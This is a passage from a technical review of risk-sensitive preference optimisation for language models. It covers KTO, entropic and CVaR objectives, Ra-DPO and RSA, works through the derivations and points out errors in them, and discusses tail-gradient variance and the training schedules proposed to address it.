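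That method starts from a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to win the comparison. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the game allows circular preferences. Suppose one answer beats every rival 60% of the time, and another always beats 60% of its rivals and always loses to the rest. Both have a mean win rate of 0.6, but at α = 0.25 the first has a CVaR of 0.6 and the second has a CVaR of 0.

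Horwitz and colleagues replace the mean win rate against the opponent's answers with a risk measure, written ρ here. The policy then maximises

E[ ρ( P(y beats y″) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y comes from the policy and the opponent draws y″. They prove that one policy playing against itself can still find the equilibrium, so training does not need a second model.

Their framework also allows risk over prompts, response pairs and groups such as annotators. Risk over opponents or groups changes the policy that training aims for, while risk over prompts or pairs only affects where a limited model makes its mistakes. This is because the framework's loss is a squared error that a flexible enough model can bring to zero everywhere, and reweighting losses of zero has no effect.

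In one experiment, a Llama model was fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF, and an answer counted as a win only if it was both preferred and safer. On the worst 12.5% of random prompts, the win rate was 37.1% with entropic risk at the stronger of two settings and 27.1% with the comparable risk-neutral method. The test used only 100 prompts, so this tail contains about 12, and the reported deviations were 9.5 and 12.3 points. On the worst quarter of prompts with mild safety problems, four of the five risk-trained models did slightly worse than the risk-neutral one.

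The comparison is harder to interpret because training applied the risk measure to opponents while the evaluation applied it to prompts, so a gain is more a side effect than a direct test of the objective. The neutral baseline also seems to have used a single opponent sample per estimate, whereas a tail estimate needs several, and the extra samples may account for part of the gain. Horwitz and colleagues report no significant loss in the average preference win rate. Their risk-adjusted policies produced answers of much more uniform quality, with a variance three to five times lower than that of the supervised model. This uniformity is useful for safety but could be a drawback where users want variety.

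### Gains and losses as people perceive them

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take their idea of risk from psychology. Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly, and become less sensitive as either grows. KTO needs no pairs, only a label that marks each response as desirable or undesirable. With ℓ for the log-ratio, training maximises the average of

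λ_D σ( β(ℓ − z₀) ) for a desirable response, and λ_U σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) ) for an undesirable one

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model, and no gradient passes through it. The coefficients λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable responses, respectively.

KTO transforms each outcome separately and then takes an ordinary mean, so it is not a tail measure. It gives extreme errors less weight, whereas CVaR gives them more. The slope of σ is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.018 four units below it, so an undesirable response that the policy has made far too likely gets about a fourteenth of the gradient weight of a borderline one. This limits the harm from a wrong label, but it also weakens the correction when the response is truly dangerous.

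When Ethayarajh and colleagues aligned the Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with KTO raised GSM8K accuracy by 13.5 points. They caution that KTO may underfit and that DPO may work better when the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions.

### Seeking the upper tail

In mathematics and coding, one correct solution among many attempts can be enough, and a wrong attempt may cost little. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reverses the sign of entropic risk:

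max E over x of (1/κ) log E[ exp(κR) ]

Across six mathematics benchmarks and five models, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, an extra percentage point of success raises the mean equally on every problem. The upper-tail measure at κ = 2 rises about four times as much if that point comes on a problem the model solves 10% of the time rather than one it solves 90% of the time. The lower-tail measure rises more on the problem the model already solves 90% of the time. CVaR at α = 0.1 is more extreme, staying at zero until the model fails on fewer than 10% of its attempts. A risk-averse objective can therefore stop a model from learning difficult problems at all.

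*RiskPO* (2025) nevertheless uses the lower tail to encourage exploration. It groups questions into bundles and gives more weight to those with low total scores, so it also concentrates on difficult material. The two methods have a similar effect in practice because *RiskPO* compares sets of questions, whereas the other method compares attempts at a single question.

### "Risk-aware" methods without a risk measure

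Some papers use "risk" to mean the danger of a request. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to examine a prompt for harm before answering it. A judge model rates the prompt's complexity on three levels and rewards safety reasoning of matching depth. A second reward favours refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones. Training maximises the average combined reward and uses no CVaR, entropic risk or other tail measure.

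The method in *Risk-Aware Preference Optimization*, by Wei and colleagues, reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on a distilled DeepSeek model from 68.7% to 5.6%. This is evidence for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the prompt, and Wei and colleagues do not claim more. Because of the title, readers could easily mistake it for evidence for risk-sensitive objectives.

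## Penalising the tail of the divergence at every token

At each position of a response, TDPO averages the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model over the vocabulary. This average can stay small even when the policy has almost stopped writing a token that the reference model would sometimes choose. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a risk measure and call the method Ra-DPO. They are concerned that drift from the reference model may damage a model's reasoning and decision-making. Their derivation follows TDPO's almost line by line, but one step that works for an average fails for a risk measure.

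### From nested values to the loss

In TDPO's notation, writing token a in state s earns the reward R(s,a) and leads to state s′. Write Φ for a risk measure whose parameter μ sets how far it departs from the mean. The value recursion in the paper is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ( V(s′) ), where V(s) is the policy's average of Q(s,a)

Read literally, this contains no risk aversion. Once the model has written a, the next state is fixed and V(s′) is a single number, which a risk measure leaves unchanged. The later proof applies Φ to the values of all possible next tokens, which gives a recursion that works:

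Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s′), where V(s) = Φ( Q(s,z) ) and z is the policy's next token

This is a nested measure, and the risk-aware advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). At every prefix the policy maximises TDPO's objective with this advantage in place of the ordinary one. The best policy therefore has the same form as before, with the risk-aware Q_ref in the exponent:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q_ref(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

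The objective takes an ordinary mean over the token the policy is choosing, so risk affects it only through the tokens that follow. For single-token responses, the optimal policy is the same as DPO's.

For longer responses it can be very different. In the earlier example, token B always leads to a reward of 0.5, and token A leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability if the reference model writes the rest. If Φ averages the worst half of outcomes, Q_ref is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and at β = 0.1 the policy chooses B 99.3% of the time. Its average reward is 0.50, compared with 0.75 for TDPO and 0.99 for DPO. After A, the trained policy would almost always write the continuation with reward 1, so the risk it avoids by choosing B exists only when the reference model finishes the response.

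Zhang and colleagues also state that a new policy has at least as high a risk-aware value as the old one if its average advantage is non-negative in every state. Their proof takes an ordinary average over the new policy's responses, so it shows only that the new policy's mean reward is at least the old policy's risk-aware value. Suppose the old policy always produces a token with reward 0.3, and the new one produces tokens with rewards 1 and 0 equally often. The average advantage is 0.2, but the mean reward over the worst half of outcomes falls from 0.3 to 0.

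The link to preferences is sound. For any Φ, the state values cancel along each response, as they do in TDPO, so the difference between two responses' summed advantages still equals the difference between their rewards.

It remains to express the advantage through the policy. Solving the formula for π* gives Q_ref(s,a) as β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(s). Zhang and colleagues require Φ to be translation invariant, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. The normalising term therefore comes out of Φ and cancels:

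A_ref(s,a) = β log[ π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ] − Φ( β log[ π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s) ] ), with z drawn from π_ref

If Φ is the mean, the second term is β times the forward KL and the result is TDPO. For other measures, Zhang and colleagues define the sequential risk ratio,

S(x,y) = Σ_i Φ( log[ π_ref(z|s_i)/π_θ(z|s_i) ] ), with z drawn from π_ref

With S_w and S_l for its values on the preferred and dispreferred responses, the two losses are

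L_Ra-DPO1 = −log σ( u − (β S_l − β S_w) )

L_Ra-DPO2 = −log σ( u − α( β S_l − sg(β S_w) ) )

These are the losses of TDPO1 and TDPO2 with the sequential risk ratio in place of the sequential KL. The first version has the same sign problem as TDPO1, and the second fixes it the same way TDPO2 does.

### The step that switches tails

The advantage contains −Φ( log[π_θ/π_ref] ), but the sequential risk ratio contains +Φ( log[π_ref/π_θ] ). The proof treats the two as equal. They are equal when Φ is a mean, because negating a quantity negates its mean, but not when Φ is a tail measure, because negating a quantity turns its highest values into its lowest.

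The dispreferred position in the earlier three-token example shows the difference. The reference model's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy's were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Let X be log[π_ref/π_θ], which is −0.470, 0.693 and 1.386 for the three tokens. The values below are not in the paper but follow from the definitions.

| Measure of X | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean, as in TDPO | 0.250 |
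| CVaR over the highest 20% | 1.386 |
| CVaR over the lowest 20% | −0.470 |
| Entropic risk that gives high values more weight, parameter 1 | 0.538 |
| Entropic risk with the sign in the paper's appendix, parameter 1 | 0 |

For rewards, a risk-averse CVaR averages the lowest outcomes. Applying it to log[π_θ/π_ref] and then changing the sign gives 1.386, from the third token, whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Applying the same CVaR to X, as the printed step does, gives −0.470, from the first token, which has become more likely.

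The second value does not work as a penalty because it would reward drift. If the policy raised the first token's probability further, to 0.9, the value would fall to −0.588, lowering the loss. The switch also makes the policy risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. In the example with tokens A and B, V would average the best half of the outcomes, and the policy would choose the gamble, A, 99.3% of the time.

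Whether the error affected the trained models depends on which Φ the code computes, and the paper describes Φ inconsistently. Its definition requires a concave measure, which is right for risk aversion about rewards. But its discussion of the loss describes CVaR as a convex, risk-averse function, and the appendix gives the version for costs, which averages the highest outcomes. With that version, the sequential risk ratio is 1.386, as the correct derivation requires. The loss is therefore right if Φ stands for the reward version in the recursion and the cost version in the loss.

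The values of μ are ambiguous too. The experiments use 0.95 to 0.99 for CVaR, and the paper describes μ only as a risk control parameter. In the appendix's formula, the level is the fraction left out, so 0.99 would mean the highest 1%. Other conventions would give very different penalties at the same position:

| What CVaR averages | μ = 0.99 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest 1 − μ of outcomes | 1.386 | 1.386 |
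| The highest μ of outcomes | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| The lowest μ of outcomes | 0.239 | 0.190 |
| The lowest 1 − μ of outcomes | −0.470 | −0.470 |

Under the two middle conventions, Ra-DPO is a small adjustment to TDPO, whose value here is 0.250. Under the appendix's formula, it is a much stronger penalty, especially where the reference model is confident. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the policy halves the probability of every other token, the forward KL is 0.0019, but the CVaR over the highest 1% is 0.69, more than 350 times as large. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reusing a published μ should first check which tail and which fraction it averages.

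### Entropic risk as a divergence

With the sign that gives high values more weight, the entropic risk of X can be written out in full:

(1/μ) log E[ exp(μX) ] = (1/μ) log Σ_z π_ref(z)^(1+μ) π_θ(z)^(−μ)

The right-hand side is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + μ between the reference model and the policy. The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the forward KL. As the order rises, the divergence puts more weight on the tokens whose probability has fallen furthest, and in the limit it depends only on the largest log-ratio. In the three-token example, the value is 0.250 at order 1, 0.538 at order 2, 1.074 at order 6 and 1.386 in the limit.

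The entropic version of Ra-DPO is therefore TDPO with a different divergence at each position. So is the CVaR version, if it averages the upper tail. That average is never below the mean, so it is positive unless the two distributions are identical. In this setting, choosing a risk measure amounts to choosing a divergence.

The derivation also moves β outside Φ, which makes the strength of the entropic version easy to misjudge. This is valid for CVaR, since multiplying every outcome by β multiplies the result by β. With entropic risk, the parameter also changes, from κ on the rewards to κβ on the log-ratios. At β = 0.1, the value of 5 used on the log-ratios in the experiments corresponds to 50 on the rewards.

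The appendix gives entropic risk as (1/μ) log E[exp(−μG)] for an outcome G. With X in place of G and μ = 1, the exponential turns each term of the average into the policy's probability for that token. These probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty is zero for every policy. For μ above 1, the formula as printed equals (μ − 1)/μ times the Rényi divergence of order μ in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reference model. The formula also violates the paper's own condition of translation invariance, because adding a positive constant to G lowers the result.

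The kind of drift that the penalty can detect depends on the direction of the divergence. For example, the policy might give half its probability to a token that the reference model chooses one time in a million, and halve the probability of all the others.

| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.69 |
| CVaR over the highest 1% of X | 0.69 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 5, high values weighted more | 0.69 |
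| Reverse KL | 6.2 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 5, sign as printed | 10.4 |

The upper-tail penalties discourage the trained model from dropping tokens that the reference model would write. They barely increase when a token that the reference model would almost never write becomes common. If that token starts a harmful answer, the formula with the wrong sign would signal the change more strongly.

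### Experiments on drift

Zhang and colleagues built their experiments on the published KTO code, with β = 0.1 and the same training settings for every method. They trained GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews with TDPO and with the CVaR version of Ra-DPO1, at μ = 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ra-DPO1 had a lower sequential KL than TDPO and similar or better reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The largest sequential KLs in the plots are about 17 on preferred responses and 12 on dispreferred ones. The sign problem in the first version of the loss would produce a higher value on the preferred side.

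They then trained Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B on Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, starting from models fine-tuned on the preferred responses. This time they compared TDPO2 with Ra-DPO2 at α = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For each α they tried the same four values of μ for CVaR, and μ = 5, 7 and 9 for entropic risk. They report that Ra-DPO2 almost always had higher reward accuracy and lower sequential KL than TDPO2, and that it reduced drift most when α was small.

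They suggest that the risk ratio stays effective even with a small coefficient because it accumulates risk step by step. A simpler explanation is that the penalty is larger. If Φ averages the upper tail, the sequential risk ratio is never smaller than the sequential KL, so the same α does not constrain Ra-DPO2 and TDPO2 equally. TDPO2 might achieve the same drift with a larger α. The plots show drift and accuracy separately against α, so they do not establish which method is more accurate at equal drift.

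The gain in accuracy also looks uncertain. Average accuracies for the 1.4B model range from about 0.53 to 0.59 across the settings, and guessing would give 0.5. In one figure, Zhang and colleagues repeat the comparison with three random seeds for the 1.4B model at α = 0.5. They describe the accuracy of the CVaR version, and of the entropic version at μ = 5, as comparable to TDPO2's, with less variation and a consistently low sequential KL. The repeated runs are therefore stronger evidence of lower drift than of higher accuracy.

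None of these experiments measures the tail itself. Sequential KL is the average that Ra-DPO was meant to improve on. A direct test would measure, for example, the largest log-ratio at each position. Zhang and colleagues also did not test reasoning or decision-making, the abilities they want to protect.

The last experiment compares how models trained on the Anthropic dialogues answer AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, ordered by the length-controlled rate. Zhang and colleagues report error margins of 1.6 to 1.9 points for the plain win rates and 0.4 to 0.6 points for the length-controlled rates.

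| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| PPO, offline variant | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

The paper names two different opponents. The caption and part of the text give a GPT-4 model from November 2023, the benchmark's usual baseline. Elsewhere, the text gives oasst_pythia_12b, an open chat model with 12 billion parameters, as the baseline for both win rates. The second is almost certainly the real opponent, and the GPT-4 model may have been the judge. A Pythia model with at most 2.8 billion parameters would not win half its comparisons against GPT-4, but it could plausibly do so against a 2023 chat model from the same family. These win rates are therefore not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 results of other methods.

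Without length control, all methods score within 2.4 points of each other, and Ra-DPO2 does no better than TDPO2. Ra-DPO2 leads TDPO2 by 3.5 points only after the adjustment for length, which suggests that it won equally often with shorter answers. This may be a real advantage, but the error margins reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues note that their theory holds only for risk measures that are concave, monotonic and translation invariant. They warn that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because it controls drift rather than harm. For safety, they recommend a method that models harm separately, and they later developed one.

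### Adding a safety constraint

That method is risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA), which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, designed for data in which annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The aim is to maximise the reward for helpfulness while keeping the expected cost, a score for harm, below a limit d. A multiplier λ turns the limit into a price on cost. With Q^r and Q^c for the risk-aware values of reward and cost, the best policy is

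π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( [ Q^r(s,a) − λ Q^c(s,a) ] / ((1 + λ)β) )

The factor 1 + λ appears because the bound on the cost contains a KL term of its own. The exponential splits into a reward part and a cost part, so training can take two stages. The first produces a helpful policy, π_r. The second uses π_r as its reference model and trains on the safety labels, aiming for

π*(a|s) ∝ π_r(a|s) exp( −Q^c(s,a)/β′ ), where β′ = (1 + λ)β/λ

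The paper omits the minus sign from the second formula, so the printed version would favour harmful tokens. It also derives π_r with the coefficient β, although the split requires (1 + λ)β. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the first stage should use 0.2. Using 0.1 would give helpfulness twice the intended weight.

The loss for the second stage is Ra-DPO2 with π_r as the reference model and the safer response as the preferred one. The proof switches tails in the same way as before, but restoring the minus sign makes that step unnecessary. The safer response has the lower cost, so the negative of the cost advantage drives the preference:

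−A^c(s,a) = β′ log[ π*(a|s)/π_r(a|s) ] + β′ Φ( log[ π_r(z|s)/π*(z|s) ] ), with z drawn from π_r

A risk-averse CVaR over costs averages the highest costs, so Φ now has the right sign and the right tail. The two errors in the printed derivation cancel, and the final loss is correct for CVaR, apart from the changes that α and the stop-gradient introduce.

The constraint is looser in practice than in the theory. Earlier methods such as Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models, adjust λ during training. Zhang and colleagues consider this unstable for language models. Their practical variant fixes λ at a larger value than necessary, then averages the weights of π_r and the safety-trained model in proportions q and 1 − q. The procedure never compares the cost with d, so the final model is not guaranteed to satisfy the limit.

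The description of RSA as suppressing rare but severe harm also needs qualifying. In the ideal solution, Q^c gives extra weight to the most harmful continuations that π_r might write, but the term in the loss measures the tail of the change in token probabilities. On an unsafe response, the tokens whose probability has fallen furthest may include the harmful ones, and the penalty resists those falls. A severe harm that appears in no training pair can influence the policy only through generalisation.

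### Results on harmful outputs

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared RSA with Safe RLHF, Ra-DPO and SACPO, which applies DPO first to helpfulness and then to safety. They used DeepSeek-R1 to score the answers to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and to 83 adversarial prompts for safety. RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than the other methods across mixing proportions. Its safety scores also varied less within most categories of harm, and it did particularly well on physical harm and pornography.

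A narrower spread is the right kind of evidence for a method aimed at the tail, but 83 prompts are too few to measure rare events. Even if a model gave one answer to each prompt and all 83 were safe, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The prompts are also split among several categories, so each box plot is based on few answers.

A second test used R-Judge, a benchmark of multi-turn interactions covering 27 risk scenarios, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the starting model. The scores measure how well the model classifies cases as safe or unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe cases it flags, specificity is the share of safe cases it clears, and F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average of recall and specificity, on which random guessing would score 50. All values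 are percentages.

| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity | Average of recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.0 | 64.0 | 39.7 | 51.9 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0 | 71.5 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3 | 72.5 | 36.5 | 54.5 |
| SACPO | 62.5 | 83.0 | 22.9 | 52.9 |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7 | 91.0 | 30.8 | 60.9 |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8 | 81.0 | 49.1 | 65.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise F1, which is misleading here. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe cases. On such a set, a model that flagged every case as unsafe would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than SACPO and both versions of Ra-DPO. The measure in the last column distinguishes better judgement from a greater tendency to flag cases as unsafe. On that measure, Ra-DPO and SACPO are close to the starting model, which fits the earlier warning that Ra-DPO is not a safety method.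 RSA with CVaR improves by 13 points, which is too much to attribute to the size of the test set, although the table reports no repeated training runs.

The improvement may not come from the risk measure, because RSA differs from SACPO both in adding a token-level penalty and in using a tail measure for it. Separating their effects would require a two-stage method that uses TDPO2's ordinary average instead of the tail measure, which the paper does not include. The benchmark also tests whether a model recognises danger in an interaction, which is a different skill from not producing harmful text.

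The results for Ra-DPO and RSA all come from the group that developed both methods. For RSA, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real safety requirements often conflict and that many do not reduce to a single constraint. Preventing criminal instructions, protecting privacy and limiting social bias may each need a separate cost function. They leave extending RSA to several changing constraints for future work.

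## What risk terms do to the gradient and to training stability

Ra-DPO replaces TDPO's average over the vocabulary with a tail measure, which changes the weight each training step gives to the whole pair and which tokens the penalty pulls back towards the reference model. Zhang and colleagues discuss only the weight. The token-level calculations in this section are not in their paper but follow from the definition of the loss, assuming that Φ averages the upper tail of log[π_ref/π_θ] and that each position has its own free logits.

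### The weight on the pair

The gradient of Ra-DPO2 has the same form as TDPO2's, with the sequential risk ratios S_w and S_l in place of the sequential KLs. With δ = βS_l − βS_w, it is

∇L = −σ( −u + αδ ) [ ∇u − αβ ∇S_l ]

Zhang and colleagues print the gradient weight for Ra-DPO1 as −u + δ, omitting the σ. The correct weight, σ(−u + δ), starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. The printed weight would start at zero, because u and δ are both zero at the start, so training would never begin. Whenever u exceeded δ, the printed weight would be negative and reverse the update. The paper's pseudocode differentiates log σ directly, so code that follows it avoids the error.

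The table extends the earlier example of two responses with 100 positions each, at β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and u = 1. For TDPO2, the sequential KL replaces S.

| Penalty | S_w | S_l | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | – | – | 0.269 |
| Mean (TDPO2) | 2.1 | 25.0 | 0.536 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 1 | 4.2 | 53.8 | 0.814 |
| CVaR over the highest 20% | 28.8 | 138.6 | 0.989 |

Under CVaR the pair has almost the largest possible weight, although the policy already separates the two responses. The two log-ratios would have to differ by 65 instead of 10 for the weight to fall back to 0.269. The upward push on the preferred response is 3.7 times as strong as under DPO, even though the penalty does not act on that response directly. DPO concentrates training on pairs that the policy gets wrong, and a large risk term weakens this because every pair with a large δ has a weight near 1.

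### The pull on individual tokens

Let X be log[π_ref/π_θ] for each token at one position. For all three measures, the gradient of the penalty is that of a weighted average of X, with weights w that sum to one and are held fixed. Raising the logit of token j increases its own log-probability by 1 − π_θ(j) and lowers every other token's by π_θ(j). The derivative of the penalty with respect to that logit is therefore

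π_θ(j) − w_j

Minimising the penalty moves the policy towards w, so w acts as a target distribution. The measures differ only in the target:

- For the mean, w is π_ref.
- For CVaR, w is π_ref restricted to the tail and rescaled to sum to one.
- For entropic risk with parameter μ, w is proportional to π_ref^(1+μ) π_θ^(−μ).

At the dispreferred position in the three-token example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the policy's are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

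| Measure | Target w | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | +0.30, −0.15, −0.15 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 1 | 0.18, 0.35, 0.47 | +0.62, −0.20, −0.42 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 5 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.96 | +0.80, +0.11, −0.91 |
| CVaR over the highest 20% | 0, 0, 1 | +0.80, +0.15, −0.95 |

A training step moves each logit against its gradient. The second token's probability has already dropped from 0.3 to 0.15. The mean raises its logit again, while CVaR lowers it further because only the third token is in the tail. Entropic risk with parameter 5, the lowest value in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, has nearly the same effect as CVaR.

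The preference update also changes the logits. In the earlier calculation for this position, they moved by about (0.08, −0.04, −0.04) under both DPO and TDPO2, in units of β times the step size. Under CVaR with the same α = 0.5, they move by (−0.10, −0.22, +0.32). The first token's logit falls instead of rising, and the second token's logit falls more than five times as fast as under DPO.

None of these gradients can explode at the logits. Each component lies between −1 and 1, and the components' absolute values sum to at most 2, even though X has no upper limit. The more plausible problems are that the gradient concentrates on very few tokens or jumps from one token to another.

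Entropic risk is more prone than CVaR to concentrating the target on a single token. Suppose the policy has made a one-in-a-million token a hundred times less likely and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. At parameter 5, that token's weight before rescaling is 10⁻⁶ × 100⁵ = 10,000, compared with about 1 for all the others together, so it receives 99.99% of the target. The entropic penalty at this position may then mainly affect a token that neither model would normally write. CVaR over the highest 1% can give the same token at most 10⁻⁶/0.01, or 0.01%, of the target, because it can multiply a token's reference probability by at most 100.

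The CVaR gradient, however, can change abruptly. With reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and policy probabilities of 0.801, 0.100 and 0.099, the third token fills the 20% tail and the gradient is (0.801, 0.100, −0.901). Swapping the last two policy probabilities changes each by only 0.001, but the gradient becomes (0.801, −0.901, 0.100). Under entropic risk with parameter 1, the same swap changes each gradient component by less than 0.01. With small steps, CVaR updates would alternate between raising the two tokens' probabilities and raise both on average, so the switching may add noise without making training diverge.

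### The first training step

Ra-DPO starts from a copy of the reference model, so every X is initially zero. At this point, the mean and entropic risk both have π_ref as their target, and their gradients are zero. CVaR has a kink here, like |x| at x = 0, so its gradient is not unique. All tokens tie for a place in the tail, and many choices of w give the same value. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a 20% tail, w could put all its weight on any one of the three tokens. The gradient could then be (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), and zero is equally valid.

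An implementation has to pick one of these gradients, usually without its author having decided which:

- Code that sorts the tokens and takes the top of the list breaks the tie by vocabulary order or some other accident, and pulls the policy towards those tokens.
- Code that computes the average excess over a threshold, and treats the threshold as a constant, handles all tied tokens alike and returns zero.
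- If the gradient also passes through the threshold, part of it falls on whichever token supplied the threshold's value.

Exact ties may also be rare in practice. Dropout or a difference in numerical precision can make the two models' outputs differ slightly, and CVaR then selects the tokens where they differ most. The gradient of the mean would be as tiny as these differences. With CVaR and a 1% tail, the pulls on the selected tokens add up to 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, even though the differences are tiny.

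These random pulls probably do limited damage. They point in different directions at different positions, so they partly cancel within a batch, and a learning rate that starts low keeps the first steps small. Starting with α at zero and raising it after some training would avoid the tie. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the starting point, and their results do not isolate its effect.

The kink also affects training after the first step, because near the reference model CVaR grows in proportion to the drift, while the forward KL grows with the square of the drift. For two tokens with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, a policy at 0.51 and 0.49 has a forward KL of 0.0002 and a CVaR over the highest half of 0.020, a hundred times as large. At 0.6 and 0.4, CVaR is only eleven times as large. A CVaR penalty therefore resists small changes that TDPO barely penalises. But it cannot hold a dispreferred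 token exactly in place when α is below 1, as in all of Zhang and colleagues' Ra-DPO2 runs, because the preference update lowers that token's logit by 1 − π_θ and the penalty can raise it by at most α times as much.

### Few samples in the tail

Ra-DPO computes the tail at a given position from the next-token probabilities, without sampling error, whereas a method that applies CVaR to rewards must estimate the tail from sampled responses. Below, α is the CVaR level, and CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

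Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning in general, with no language models involved. The standard estimate of the CVaR gradient from N samples is

(1/(αN)) Σ (R_i − q) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x_i), summed over the samples with R_i ≤ q

where q is the α-quantile of the rewards in the batch. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, only 20 samples count. If those samples are individually as noisy as the rest, the error of the estimate is √20 ≈ 4.5 times what it would be with all 400. Greenberg and colleagues describe the cost as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α. Tajwar and colleagues note that noisy policy gradients slow convergence and can even lead to worse solutions.

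A small tail can also remove the gradient entirely. Suppose a quarter of all outcomes share the same lowest reward and α is 0.05. The quantile q then equals that reward. Outcomes above q don't count, and for those at q the factor R_i − q is zero, so nothing remains to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call the result "blindness to success", because the policy may be succeeding in many episodes without training ever using them. If a fraction b of outcomes share the lowest reward, they prove that the chance of escaping within n steps is at most

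n · exp( −2N(b − α)² )

For b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, this is below one in ten million even over a million steps.

In one example, a maze has a short path to the goal that passes a guard post. A guard is present 20% of the time and then imposes an average penalty of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. A longer path avoids the post. In training with CVaR at α = 0.05, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes all reached neither guard nor goal and had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero. The agent never learned to prefer the long path.

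For language models, the tail gradient is most likely to vanish in the same way when answers are graded only as right or wrong, since all wrong answers then get the same reward. A learned reward model seldom gives exactly equal scores, so the lowest-reward responses usually still provide some gradient, though it comes only from those poor responses.

### Schedules, smoother measures and larger batches

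Greenberg and colleagues' remedy for blindness is to start with the whole batch and shrink the tail gradually. At step m of M, the level is

α′ = max( α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(ρM) )

They set ρ = 0.8, so the level reaches α after 80% of training. For the maze, with α = 0.05 and 250 steps, the level is 0.525 at step 100 and 0.05 from step 200 onwards. The early phase includes the successful episodes, and the constant final phase lets training settle on a fixed objective. They describe the exact shape of the schedule as a heuristic.

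In the maze, the schedule alone let the agent learn from successful episodes, but it learned the short, risky path because early training was no longer risk-averse. Starting from a risk-neutral policy had the same effect. Greenberg and colleagues added a sampler that generates difficult conditions more often, such as an expensive guard, and reweights the episodes to correct for the oversampling. With the sampler alone, the agent did not learn from successful episodes. It learned the long path only when the schedule and sampler were combined. In a driving simulation with α = 0.01, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while ordinary CVaR training did worse in the tail than training on the mean.

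In RA-RLHF, Chaudhary and colleagues apply the gradual schedule to language models under the name "soft risk", using GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B as base models. For language models, the equivalent of the sampler would be to draw difficult prompts more often. The maze results suggest that a schedule may need such a sampler when the cautious strategy looks worse on average, but those results come from a linear policy in a small simulated environment.

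A smooth risk measure, such as entropic risk, is an alternative to the schedule. Entropic risk uses every sample, so a success always contributes to the gradient. If 10% of answers are right, CVaR at α = 0.1 has no gradient, while entropic risk at κ = 2 has a gradient 47% as large as that of the mean. But entropic risk still has the variance problem. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, its exponential weights reduce N samples to an effective sample size of N·exp(−κ²s²). With 400 samples, that is about 147 when κs is 1 and only 7 when κs is 2, fewer than the 20 that CVaR uses at α = 0.05.

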